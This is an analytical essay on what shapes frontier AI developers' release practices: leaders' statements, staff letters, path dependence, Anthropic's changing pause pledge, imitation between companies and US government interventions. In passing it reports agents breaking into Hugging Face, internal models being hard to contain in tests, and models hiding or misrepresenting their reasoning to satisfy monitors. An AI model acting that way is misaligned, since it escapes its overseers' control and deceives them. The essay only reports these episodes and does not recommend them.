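On 12 September 2026, the heads of several competing developers took public positions on the same proposal, which makes their statements easier to compare. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the access an employee has. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

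Amodei's statements match his company's conduct better than the other leaders' statements match theirs. Three months earlier, he had proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government be able to block a model that outside testers found too dangerous. The Mythos delay and the November release pause fit his statements. Dropping the pledge to pause fits them less well, and so does releasing two new models eight weeks after he called for a slower pace.

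Amodei's life also shows how hard it is to predict a policy from a biography. His father died of a rare illness in 2006, and within four years a new treatment had turned it from 50% fatal to 95% curable. He told Big Technology that he gets "really angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down, because he knows that people can die when progress is delayed by a few years. Someone who knew only about his father's death might have expected him to release everything as fast as possible. Upper-echelons theory can explain either fast release or caution afterwards, so it is of limited use for forecasting.

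Altman's position changed during 2026, or at least became more explicit. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months later, only nine months after Altman had declared the "Code Red". A fixed trait of Altman's can't explain both decisions, but a change in his beliefs or more dangerous models could.

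He also ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026, calling one "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* adds that OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027, so ruling out 2026 may have meant giving up very little.

Google's conduct fits Hassabis's statements less well. He called for an international standards body to help set protocols for new models, and only months later Google made a rapid series of Gemini 4 releases. However, Hassabis runs a subsidiary, so he has less latitude than Amodei, and Google did plan a restricted tier for cyber work.

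Zuckerberg has sounded the least worried of the five. Around the time of Amodei's essay, he was urging Washington to help American companies beat their Chinese rivals, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* Meta's low score for safeguards in some rankings is consistent with his apparent lack of worry, but Meta has also changed its release policy under his leadership.

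### Elon Musk and xAI

Musk is the hardest case for the theory, because he has warned about AI for years, yet his company has one of the weakest published safety records of any leading developer. In 2023 he wrote that artificial general intelligence was "significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons", according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says He's Been 'Sounding the Alarm' on AI*. The same year he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and founded xAI. He has put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10–20%, and he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he feared a "Terminator outcome".

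Elon Musk shared Dario Amodei's essay an hour after it appeared, with the comment "Dario is right." ABC Color's *Elon Musk coincide con sus rivales Anthropic y OpenAI* (2026) notes that he didn't expressly commit his own company to outside evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his next comment, that he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

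xAI's record, including the release of Grok 4 above its own draft thresholds, gives little sign of such a policy. Musk's control over the company is about as complete as any leader's in the industry, so a lack of latitude can't account for this.

One possible explanation, whether or not Musk means what he says, is that people who believe AI is dangerous can still disagree about what a developer should do. A leader might conclude that everyone should slow down, or that the safest course is to build the technology before somebody worse does. Amodei holds a version of the second view, arguing that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian governments. To predict staged deployment, we would need to know what a leader believes a restricted release achieves, and Musk has said much less about that than about extinction.

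xAI's position in the market may matter as well. Alberto judges that two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier, which would give xAI less reason to stage its releases. It may also test and restrict its models more than it discloses. Even with those allowances, the case counts against using a leader's alarm as a predictor. A specific promise that outsiders can check, like the one Amodei and Altman made about evaluators, is probably more informative, though it will take some time to see whether they keep it.

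Political support for the leaders' position was also weak. President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down within two days. Grech noted in *Dario Is Right* (17 September 2026) that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea since. However, Alberto quotes a reply in which Altman suggested that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

### Hiring, departures and the July 2026 letter

Employees can put pressure on a developer whatever its leader believes, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and rivals want to hire them. This pressure does not always favour caution, since OpenAI's staff used it in November 2023 to help bring Altman back.

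Hiring is the gentlest form of pressure. Amodei has recruits tell rivals why they chose Anthropic. thezvi argues that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so rivals may overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits.

Departures are more public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the companies cared more about outdoing each other than about safety. His resignation got a lot of attention, and Alberto thinks it helped Amodei's essay get a good reception a few days later. There is no evidence that the resignation delayed a model. A resignation also removes a worried person from the meetings where the company decides what to release, which is a drawback for anyone who wants more caution.

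The largest collective effort was an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July. The signers asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that progress might outrun people's ability to control the resulting systems, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter passed 1,200 signatures within about a day.

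The letter is good evidence of what many employees think but weaker evidence that they put pressure on their employers. Amodei signed it, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when Gold's report appeared. The signers made no demand about any company's releases, and two non-profits helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Some signers had doubts about deliberate pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought it might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

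The distribution of signatures is more interesting. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who took staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

thezvi found only one major American developer, xAI, conspicuously missing from the signatories. Ranking the companies by number of signatories gives the same order as the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking. Worried employees may make a company more careful, but a careful company may also attract worried employees, and people sign more readily when their chief executive has signed. The number of signatories isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

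### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates" at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources also said that those models had become difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some of them hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the company, and whether to train new ones at all.

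Some researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The companies didn't deny a problem. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even at a cost, and had delayed pretraining to improve security.

Mills had two dozen sources, a large number for a story like this, and they agreed on the main point. But they were anonymous, and Mills did not say how many came from each company or how many still worked there. Critics of management also have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented colleagues do. So the report is fairly strong evidence that the debate existed, but much weaker evidence of how many employees held each view. The fear about profits was also a prediction, and Mills didn't identify a model that executives had released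 over their staff's objections.

Six days after the leak, Amodei announced Anthropic's pause in general releases. That is little time to plan such a step, so the leak may not have prompted it. The leak may have made it harder to release a model quietly, but outsiders can't observe that effect.

If the companies adopted the proposal to keep their best models internal, the public would be safer from misuse, but the models could still escape or do damage from inside, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Anthropic's spokesperson likewise told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some employees who want fewer public releases are therefore asking for only the first stage of staged deployment, internal use.

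### Telling a leader's effect from a company's

The methods management researchers use to measure a chief executive's influence can't be applied to AI developers without changes. Quigley and Graffin had to exclude every company with only one chief executive, because they couldn't separate that person's influence from the company's. The same rule would exclude Anthropic, Meta and xAI. OpenAI would provide little data, because its only change of chief executive since it released ChatGPT lasted five days.

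The most informative case would be a company that stages its releases and gets a new leader with different views, while its owners, market and models stay the same. If the company stopped staging releases within a few months, the leader's beliefs would look more important than its routines and incentives, and if it continued, they would look less important. Meta and OpenAI have each changed their practice under the same leader, so a leader's settled character can't be the whole explanation, though the leaders may have changed their minds.

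After Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, OpenAI built access tiers and shelved a finished model. This suggests that staged deployment at OpenAI didn't depend on him. But its models were also far more dangerous by then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of his departure.

Managers below the chief executive might provide more cases. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle analysed 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers, and found that the other managers also affected company performance, though less than chief executives did. AI researchers of that rank do change employers. John Schulman, for example, co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. A study could test whether such people bring release practices with them to new employers, but it would first have to establish which of them had a say in releases.

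Even a change of chief executive could be misleading evidence of whether leaders matter, because a board that likes the current policy will look for a successor who agrees with it. An unexpected departure, such as one due to illness, would be better evidence. But the new leader would still be working with employees hired by the old one, many of whom came because of the old leader's views.

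## Path dependence: how early choices shape later releases

A company's release policy is path dependent if its earlier releases make some ways of releasing later models easier than others. Existing monitoring software, customer contracts and public promises have this effect, and the company still has them when a new chief executive takes over.

In a path-dependent process, each choice makes a similar choice more likely next time. This is easy to confuse with mere persistence. A company with the same owners, customers and rivals as last year will probably make the same decision again, whether or not the first decision influenced the second. Imprinting also differs from path dependence, because an imprint only has to last and need not make similar choices more likely. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations take on features of the period in which they are founded,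 and can keep those features long after the original reasons have gone. For example, OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit research laboratory, and some of its habits may date from then.

The three ideas predict different outcomes when circumstances change. A policy that merely persisted should change soon afterwards, an imprinted policy should survive, and a path-dependent policy should be harder to change the longer the company has followed it.

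### Arthur's urn

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into one of them, even if it is not the most efficient. It also shows that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not be enough to dislodge that technology.

The usual illustration of path dependence is an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The chance of drawing red is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one red, and 3/4 after two, so the probability of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Without the added balls, it would be 1/8. *History Matters* explains that if k of the first r draws were red, the next is red with probability (k + 1)/(r + 2). The proportion of red balls eventually settles near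 a fixed value, but every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. Early draws affect this value most. The first draw changes the chance of red from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while the hundredth changes it by less than one percentage point.

A red ball represents a staged release, and a black ball represents a release to everyone at once. Over five releases, a company whose choices follow the urn model has a one in three chance of making the same choice every time, compared with one in sixteen for a company that decides by coin toss. Among twelve companies, we would expect four to make the same choice every time under the urn model and fewer than one under the coin-toss model.

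Consistent records don't prove that the urn is the right model. Suppose instead that each company has a fixed probability p of staging any release, that p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that past releases have no effect. The chance of three staged releases in a row is the average of p³, which is also 1/4. The two models also agree on the probability of every other sequence, so even a complete list of releases could not distinguish path dependence from a fixed tendency that a company got from its founders. Distinguishing them requires evidence about how earlier choices affected later costs, or cases in which something made a company depart from its earlier practice.

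### What could reinforce a release policy

*Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) likens the information channels and codes that an organisation needs to durable capital such as machinery. These channels and codes are expensive to set up, but they continue to work once they exist. A system for vetting users and monitoring their requests fits this description well.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes what Anthropic had to do to stop people tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is well informed but not neutral. Staff had to build classifiers into the systems that serve the models, keep the classifiers cheap to run, deal with complaints about blocked requests, decide which customers to exempt, and get partners that host the models to run the same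 checks. These tasks fell to departments with different managers and priorities. Anthropic can reuse most of this work for its next model.

An earlier investment could lead two otherwise identical companies to release their models differently. Suppose a vetting and monitoring system costs $50 million to build and $5 million to operate for each release, and staging a release is worth $20 million to the company (all three figures are invented). A company without the system would have to spend $55 million to gain $20 million, so it releases the model to everyone. A company that already has the system, perhaps because an accident once forced it to build one, pays only $5 million, so it stages the release.

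Contracts can have a similar effect. In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) required its contracts to hold distributors to safety measures the same as or similar to its own. A company with such contracts can restrict a new model without renegotiating each contract. But a contract that promises customers the newest model on the day it is released would make a staged release more expensive.

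Staff can reinforce a policy if they join because they like it. Researchers who want to publish their work will prefer a developer of open models, and may then resist a move to closed ones. Public promises hold a company to its policy because breaking one would be embarrassing to explain. Open weights also attract outside programmers who build tools for a model and expect a successor, which would tend to keep the developer publishing weights. Path dependence can therefore work against staging as easily as for it.

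### The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis are the best-known critics of path dependence. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) divides it into three degrees, which Mises Daily summarises. In the first, a decision lasts. In the second, people decide without good information and later regret it. In the third, they could have known that another choice was better but ended up with the worse one, typically because they couldn't coordinate. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common, but argue that the third, the only real economic error, depends on implausible assumptions. When a path's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, somebody usually has a reason to abandon it.

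This objection is stronger for companies than for markets, because a chief executive can order a new release policy, while millions of typists may be unable to agree on a better keyboard. Foresight also weakens the example above. Each staged release brings in $15 million more than it costs to operate, so a company that expects at least four of them should build the system without waiting for an accident. Lock-in then occurs only if the company is short-sighted, short of money, or unsure whether its next models will be dangerous. Such uncertainty seems fairly common.

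Path dependence probably can't hold a developer to a policy that has become very expensive, but it could still determine the choice between options that cost about the same. The shifts at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic give some idea of how expensive a policy can become before a developer changes it.

### OpenAI from the GPT-3 API to ChatGPT

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 but not those of GPT-3, which it began offering through an API in June 2020. It explained that sales would pay for research, that few outsiders had the hardware to run such a large model, and that it could cut off people who misused an API. Only the last reason concerns safety, and the commercial ones might well have been enough on their own. In September 2020 OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, which gave it another reason not to publish the weights.

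OpenAI wrote usage rules and built filters while it still required approval for users and their applications. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021, after about seventeen months, saying that its safeguards had improved enough. In 2022 its image generator DALL-E 2 went from a small group of testers to open registration in under six months. We would expect this second rollout to be faster if OpenAI could reuse rules and filters from the first. But by that summer people could download Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator, so competition may have sped up the release.

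On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" open to anyone who registered. OpenAI hosted the model but hardly staged outside access to it. It already had experience with closely related models in the API, so it may have thought the chatbot added little risk. The accounts, servers and filters that let a company admit users gradually also let it admit everyone at once and make corrections afterwards.

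Hosting therefore looks more like a precondition for easy staging than a cause of it. OpenAI could not have offered the tiers for GPT-5.5 if users had been running the model on their own machines. But Google, Anthropic and xAI also host their leading models, and their release practices differ considerably. Hosting helps distinguish these companies from open-weight developers but does little to predict the differences among them.

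Five years of hosting its models did not lock OpenAI into that approach either. In August 2025 it published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Because no later stages would follow publication, OpenAI delayed the release itself, which Altman postponed in July for more safety tests.

### Meta from Llama to Muse

In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied and whom it approved case by case. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online for everybody. In July, Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that let almost any business use it. The leak may have made this more open release more likely. It showed that vetting people before they download a file gives little protection, which would have made another restricted release look pointless. The leak can't have been the only reason, since Meta also stood to gain if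 models became cheap and interchangeable.

Most of the mechanisms that reinforce an early choice then had time to take effect. Many programmers built on Llama, Meta used its openness to recruit researchers, and in 2024 Zuckerberg published a long defence of open models. Meta was therefore the large American company most likely to become locked into releasing open weights, if any could be.

Meta nevertheless released Muse Spark, the successor to its Llama models, as a closed model in April 2026. Llama 4 had disappointed many users a year earlier, and Zuckerberg had set up a new laboratory under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. Zuckerberg was already writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. The switch to a closed model took roughly a year, after a little over two years of open releases.

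The community turned out to have little influence over Meta. Most of its members had paid Meta nothing, and they could keep the old Llama weights or switch to Chinese open models. Meta's change of policy therefore hurt them more than it hurt Meta. Staff who favoured openness did not prevent the change either, perhaps because the new laboratory brought in so many other people. This is roughly what Liebowitz and Margolis would predict.

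In August 2026 Meta partly returned to open releases by publishing the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, while Zuckerberg urged the US government to lower the barriers for open models. Meta now seems to decide model by model whether to publish the weights. Its experience with licences and outside programmers presumably made the return easier, which would be a weak form of path dependence.

Meta had commercial reasons to stop giving its best models away, and a company can close a model without staging its release. But hosting did give Meta more options. It loosened its promise about "high"-risk models the same month it released Muse Spark. Releasing high-risk models with mitigations makes more sense when the company hosts them, because users can't train the safeguards out. The link between the policy change and the release is an inference from their dates.

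The clearest sign of adoption in practice came in September 2026, when Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was responding to calls for an industry-wide slowdown, which he implied was unnecessary, so he had a reason to present the delay as proof of responsibility. Developers of open models can also delay releases, as OpenAI did in 2025. The delay is poor evidence that Meta's move to closed models made it more careful, since Meta's models having become more dangerous would explain it at least as well.

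### The origin of Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's case is a better test of promises because the company made an unusually specific one. In 2023, Karnofsky and METR, then called ARC Evals, were developing the idea of a responsible scaling policy, an early form of frontier safety framework. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required.

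Anthropic committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the requirements for the corresponding level. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods. It aimed to set the tests to trigger while the model was still about a factor of six short of being dangerous. If a test triggered and the security measures for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff analysed the risk. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

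The pledge changed in steps. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, describes the 2024 exception.

| Version | Date | When Anthropic would pause or delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | When it lacks adequate safeguards, but it may lower its requirements if a rival is about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones |
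| 3.0 | February 2026 | When it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | As in 3.0, with a statement that it may consider pausing in other cases too |

### Why Anthropic dropped it

The pledge required little at first. It became relevant in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its new models fell below the third safety level. By then it had the required safeguards, but it had also made the requirement slightly easier. On 14 May, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the relevant threats did not require protection against such insiders. That may be right, but the timing suggests that a company can adjust a promise as the date for keeping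 it approaches. In a more trivial example from 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days late and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026).

The next levels would have been far harder to meet. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. The old policy was generally understood to require protection against theft by states once models had those capabilities. He saw no way to achieve this in time without halting development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much.

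Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version: tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed a threshold, governments had done little, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, as reported by Firstpost. Karnofsky puts more weight on faults in the original design. He says declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have been so damaging that staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't, though he doesn't think they made any unreasonable calls. If he is right about the pressure, a promise that would be very damaging to carry out can distort the tests that are supposed to trigger it, even if no one breaks the promise.

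thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Karnofsky answers that the policy was always open to revision and always contained escape clauses. Both points are true, but the first version's exception was very narrow, and he concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees saying that outsiders should absolutely hold the company to the policy. In 2024, Karnofsky had written for the Carnegie Endowment that developers should delay a model if its safeguards weren't ready.

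Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new version at first but came to prefer it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

### What survived the rewrite

Anthropic abandoned the pledge after 29 months, before it had ever forced a long pause. The pledge was somewhat binding, since it lasted for about a year while Karnofsky, who was in charge of improving the policy, pushed for the change. He complains that people treated the policy as a "sacred cow". But a year is a modest test of commitment compared with a pause that might last several years.

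The safeguards Anthropic had already built were more durable. Its 2026 policy commits it to maintain or improve its third-level protections whatever its competitors do, and Williams and Freund found that it had not weakened any existing measure. Access tiers lasted as well. In 2023 Anthropic proposed giving vetted users, such as cancer researchers, capabilities it would withhold from the public. In 2024 it was developing the vetting process, and by 2026 the protections it promised to keep included exemptions for trusted users.

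We would expect this pattern from David's comparison with durable capital, and Karnofsky describes one way it works. When someone at Anthropic suggests loosening a safeguard, colleagues often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next safeguards report. But Anthropic also says that these protections came at a reasonable cost. A company with no such history might keep them for that reason alone, so we can't tell from this case how much the history contributed.

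Dropping the pledge did not make Anthropic's releases less cautious in the months that followed. According to Amodei, the Mythos delay lasted until June, and the pause in general releases followed in November. Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. Karnofsky could still be right, since Amodei seems to have made the November decision at his own discretion. If so, Amodei can also end the pause at his own discretion.

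## Governments, law and imitation between companies

AI developers watch each other and deal with the same governments. Twelve of them published frontier safety frameworks within a year and a half, and the leading ones now give vetted security workers access to model capabilities that they withhold from everyone else. If a company does these things because a rival did or a government asked, its owners, leaders and earlier choices explain less of its behaviour.

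The standard account of why organisations grow alike is *The Iron Cage Revisited*, in which the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main forces behind this process, which they called isomorphism. It takes three forms. In coercive isomorphism, an organisation adopts a practice because a government, or someone else it depends on, expects it to. In mimetic isomorphism, an organisation that is unsure what works copies another that seems to know. In normative isomorphism, people with the same professional training and contacts bring the same idea of good practice to different employers.

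These routes should leave different traces in the record:

| Route | Timing of adoption | Wording of policies | Who adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Bunched around a government's deadline or order | Close to the government's text | Companies under that government's influence, including unwilling ones |
| Imitation | Spread out, after a visible first adopter | Borrows the first adopter's terms | Companies that are least sure what to do |
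| Professional norms | Gradual, with no obvious leader | Close to guidance from shared advisers | Companies that employ or consult the same people |

Companies can also adopt similar controls without influencing each other. If several developers' models become dangerous around the same time, each developer may restrict access for its own reasons.

### The order in which the frameworks appeared

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. Naver and Magic published theirs that summer. The other seven of the twelve came out in February 2025.

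That bunching occurred because the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish a framework before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. If the seven had been copying Anthropic, they probably would not have waited 17 months and then all published at once. The pressure was mild, since the commitments were voluntary and Mistral signed them without publishing a framework. It also had more effect on whether companies published frameworks than on what the frameworks contained. Every signer had agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve policies.

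The first three frameworks are harder to explain. Their dates fit imitation, since OpenAI published three months after Anthropic and Google DeepMind eight months after. But the British government was also pushing these companies. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and one of the practices it recommended was "responsible capability scaling". The week before the summit, OpenAI announced the team that would develop its framework. METR had also been working on the idea with Karnofsky before any company published a policy, so all three developers could draw on the same advisers.

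The companies' wording leaves open whether they copied one another or drew on a shared source. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, OpenAI rated each kind of danger from low to critical, and Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels", but all three pair dangerous abilities with required safeguards. Google DeepMind credited the wider discussion of responsible capability scaling, the British government's phrase. This suggests a shared source more than copying, although a company copying a rival would have good reason to invent its own labels.

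### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's leaders have long said that they want to start a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves responsibly in public makes it awkward for its rivals not to do the same. A practice counts as evidence of this only if a rival adopted it after Anthropic did and because of Anthropic's example. Rivals' early frameworks clearly came after Anthropic's. Anthropic's example may have prompted them, but the British request and the shared advisers would probably have produced something similar anyway, perhaps later and in a vaguer form.

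Better evidence comes from September 2026, when Altman made a promise about outside evaluators in direct response to Amodei's. Influence between companies is rarely this clear. But a promise is easy to make before anyone has to keep it, and this one was about evaluators rather than releases.

A company's example can also make others less strict. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its framework that lets it loosen its commitments if rivals are less careful, much like the one Anthropic had added the previous October. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or the two companies may have arrived at the exception separately because both worried about being the only one to stop. People who defend the race to the top tend to count only the spread of practices they like.

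### Whether OpenAI copied Mythos Preview

Access tiers for cybersecurity look like a good test of imitation, because the two leading developers introduced them within months of each other. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Readies Rollout of New Cyber Model as Industry Shifts to Defense* (2026) described Anthropic as setting the precedent when it restricted Mythos Preview to chosen partners, with OpenAI following a similar plan. The dates show the opposite order:

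- 10 December 2025: OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announces that a programme of tiered access for cyber defenders will start soon.
- 18 December 2025: OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes a pilot, by invitation only, for security professionals with a record of disclosing vulnerabilities responsibly.
- 5 February 2026: OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the pilot its name and opens it alongside the GPT-5.3-Codex model.
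- 7 April 2026: Anthropic gives Mythos Preview only to partners in a new scheme, Project Glasswing, as Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted the same day.
- 14 April 2026: OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) extends the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with more tiers and a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

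OpenAI announced its programme four months before Mythos Preview and began it two months later. The April expansion came a week after Anthropic's announcement, so OpenAI may have announced it earlier than planned. OpenAI is less likely to have conceived the expansion that week, since it had promised tiers in December and had to train a separate model.

OpenAI also used the April post to distinguish its approach. It wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred identity checks that anyone could apply to pass. Although OpenAI didn't name Anthropic, the description fits what Anthropic had just done with Glasswing. By October, Anthropic (2026) had moved closer to OpenAI's approach. It had expanded its own Cyber Verification Program into three tiers that security teams could apply for, and moved the Glasswing partners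 into one of them. Anthropic may have been imitating OpenAI, although the press had expected imitation in the other direction. It may also have done what any company does when a scheme outgrows a hand-picked list.

Anthropic had proposed special access for vetted users in 2023, so neither company invented the idea in 2025. People who work on AI safety at different companies also exchange ideas directly. OpenAI says it uses the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, to develop a shared view of threats and best practices with other developers, which is an example of the normative route. OpenAI also attributed its programme to a steep rise in its own models' hacking skills, so a common danger could explain both schemes without any copying.

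The more demanding part of Anthropic's example, keeping Mythos Preview from the general public altogether, did not spread. About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone and restricted only the versions that refuse fewer requests. The models may not have been equally dangerous, but the contrast suggests that developers copy each other's less demanding precautions sooner than the more demanding ones.

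### Washington's interventions of June and July 2026

Until 2026, the US government asked AI developers for promises and left release decisions to them. That changed in June, under a White House that had otherwise tried to loosen AI oversight and stop states from writing their own rules.

President Trump signed an executive order under which developers would voluntarily offer the government their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Officials and companies had 60 days to agree on the details, according to NDTV Profit. According to a Reuters report on TechCentral, the 30 days would come before a release to "trusted partners". If that is right, deployment under the order would be staged, with officials as the first users. The New Indian Express reported that the White House had explained little about which models the order covered or how the government would enforce it.

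On 12 June the government used export controls, a much less targeted measure, to order Anthropic to keep every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two products run on the same model. Anthropic had built Fable 5 for the public and blocked it from cybersecurity work, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and fewer users. Anthropic said it couldn't reliably comply with a ban based on nationality, so it disabled both products for everyone. It believed officials had acted after finding that users could trick Fable 5 into ignoring its safeguards.

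Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners instead of the public, saying the government had requested this. The partners were American, though their staff abroad could also use the model. NDTV Profit reports that the government approved the names, while TechCentral and The New Indian Express report only that OpenAI shared them. Altman evidently thought the government's role was more than a formality. He wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

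On the same day, Anthropic announced that it could again offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 around the start of July, after Anthropic added safeguards. About a week later, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public. Axios reported that the administration approved the wider launch after further tests and meetings with the company, according to a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail. Mythos remained limited to trusted organisations.

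Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had lost its Pentagon contracts for refusing to let its models be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The request to OpenAI makes that less convincing as a full explanation. Still, the government treated the two companies differently, since it gave Anthropic a binding order after its launch but made a request of OpenAI before its launch.

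### Whether staging on request counts as adoption

GPT-5.6 meets all three conditions of the test: OpenAI limited access at first, did so because it feared misuse, and widened access after more testing. It meets the last condition more strongly than GPT-2 or Trusted Access for Cyber, where OpenAI alone decided whether the evidence was good enough. For GPT-5.6, somebody outside the company apparently had to agree, and a bad result could have kept the model restricted.

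OpenAI staged the preview in response to the US government's fears rather than its own. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" and that it was going along because that was the quickest way to a broad release. Without the government's request, it would probably have released the model generally and kept only its most permissive cyber versions for vetted users, as it had with GPT-5.5. The preview therefore counts as staged deployment, but it is weak evidence of OpenAI's own inclination to stage releases. Comparisons between developers should record the release and its cause separately, so that they don't credit OpenAI's board or leaders with the government's decision.

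This is coercive isomorphism in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, which includes informal pressure, even though OpenAI could have refused. The government had just caused OpenAI's main competitor to take its best products offline, so OpenAI had good reason to consider the consequences of refusing.

The Fable 5 episode fits the definition less well, because Anthropic had already released the model before withdrawing it. Access returned only after new safeguards, which resembles the later steps of a staged release. But the original order divided users by citizenship, which does not show how safe a customer is.

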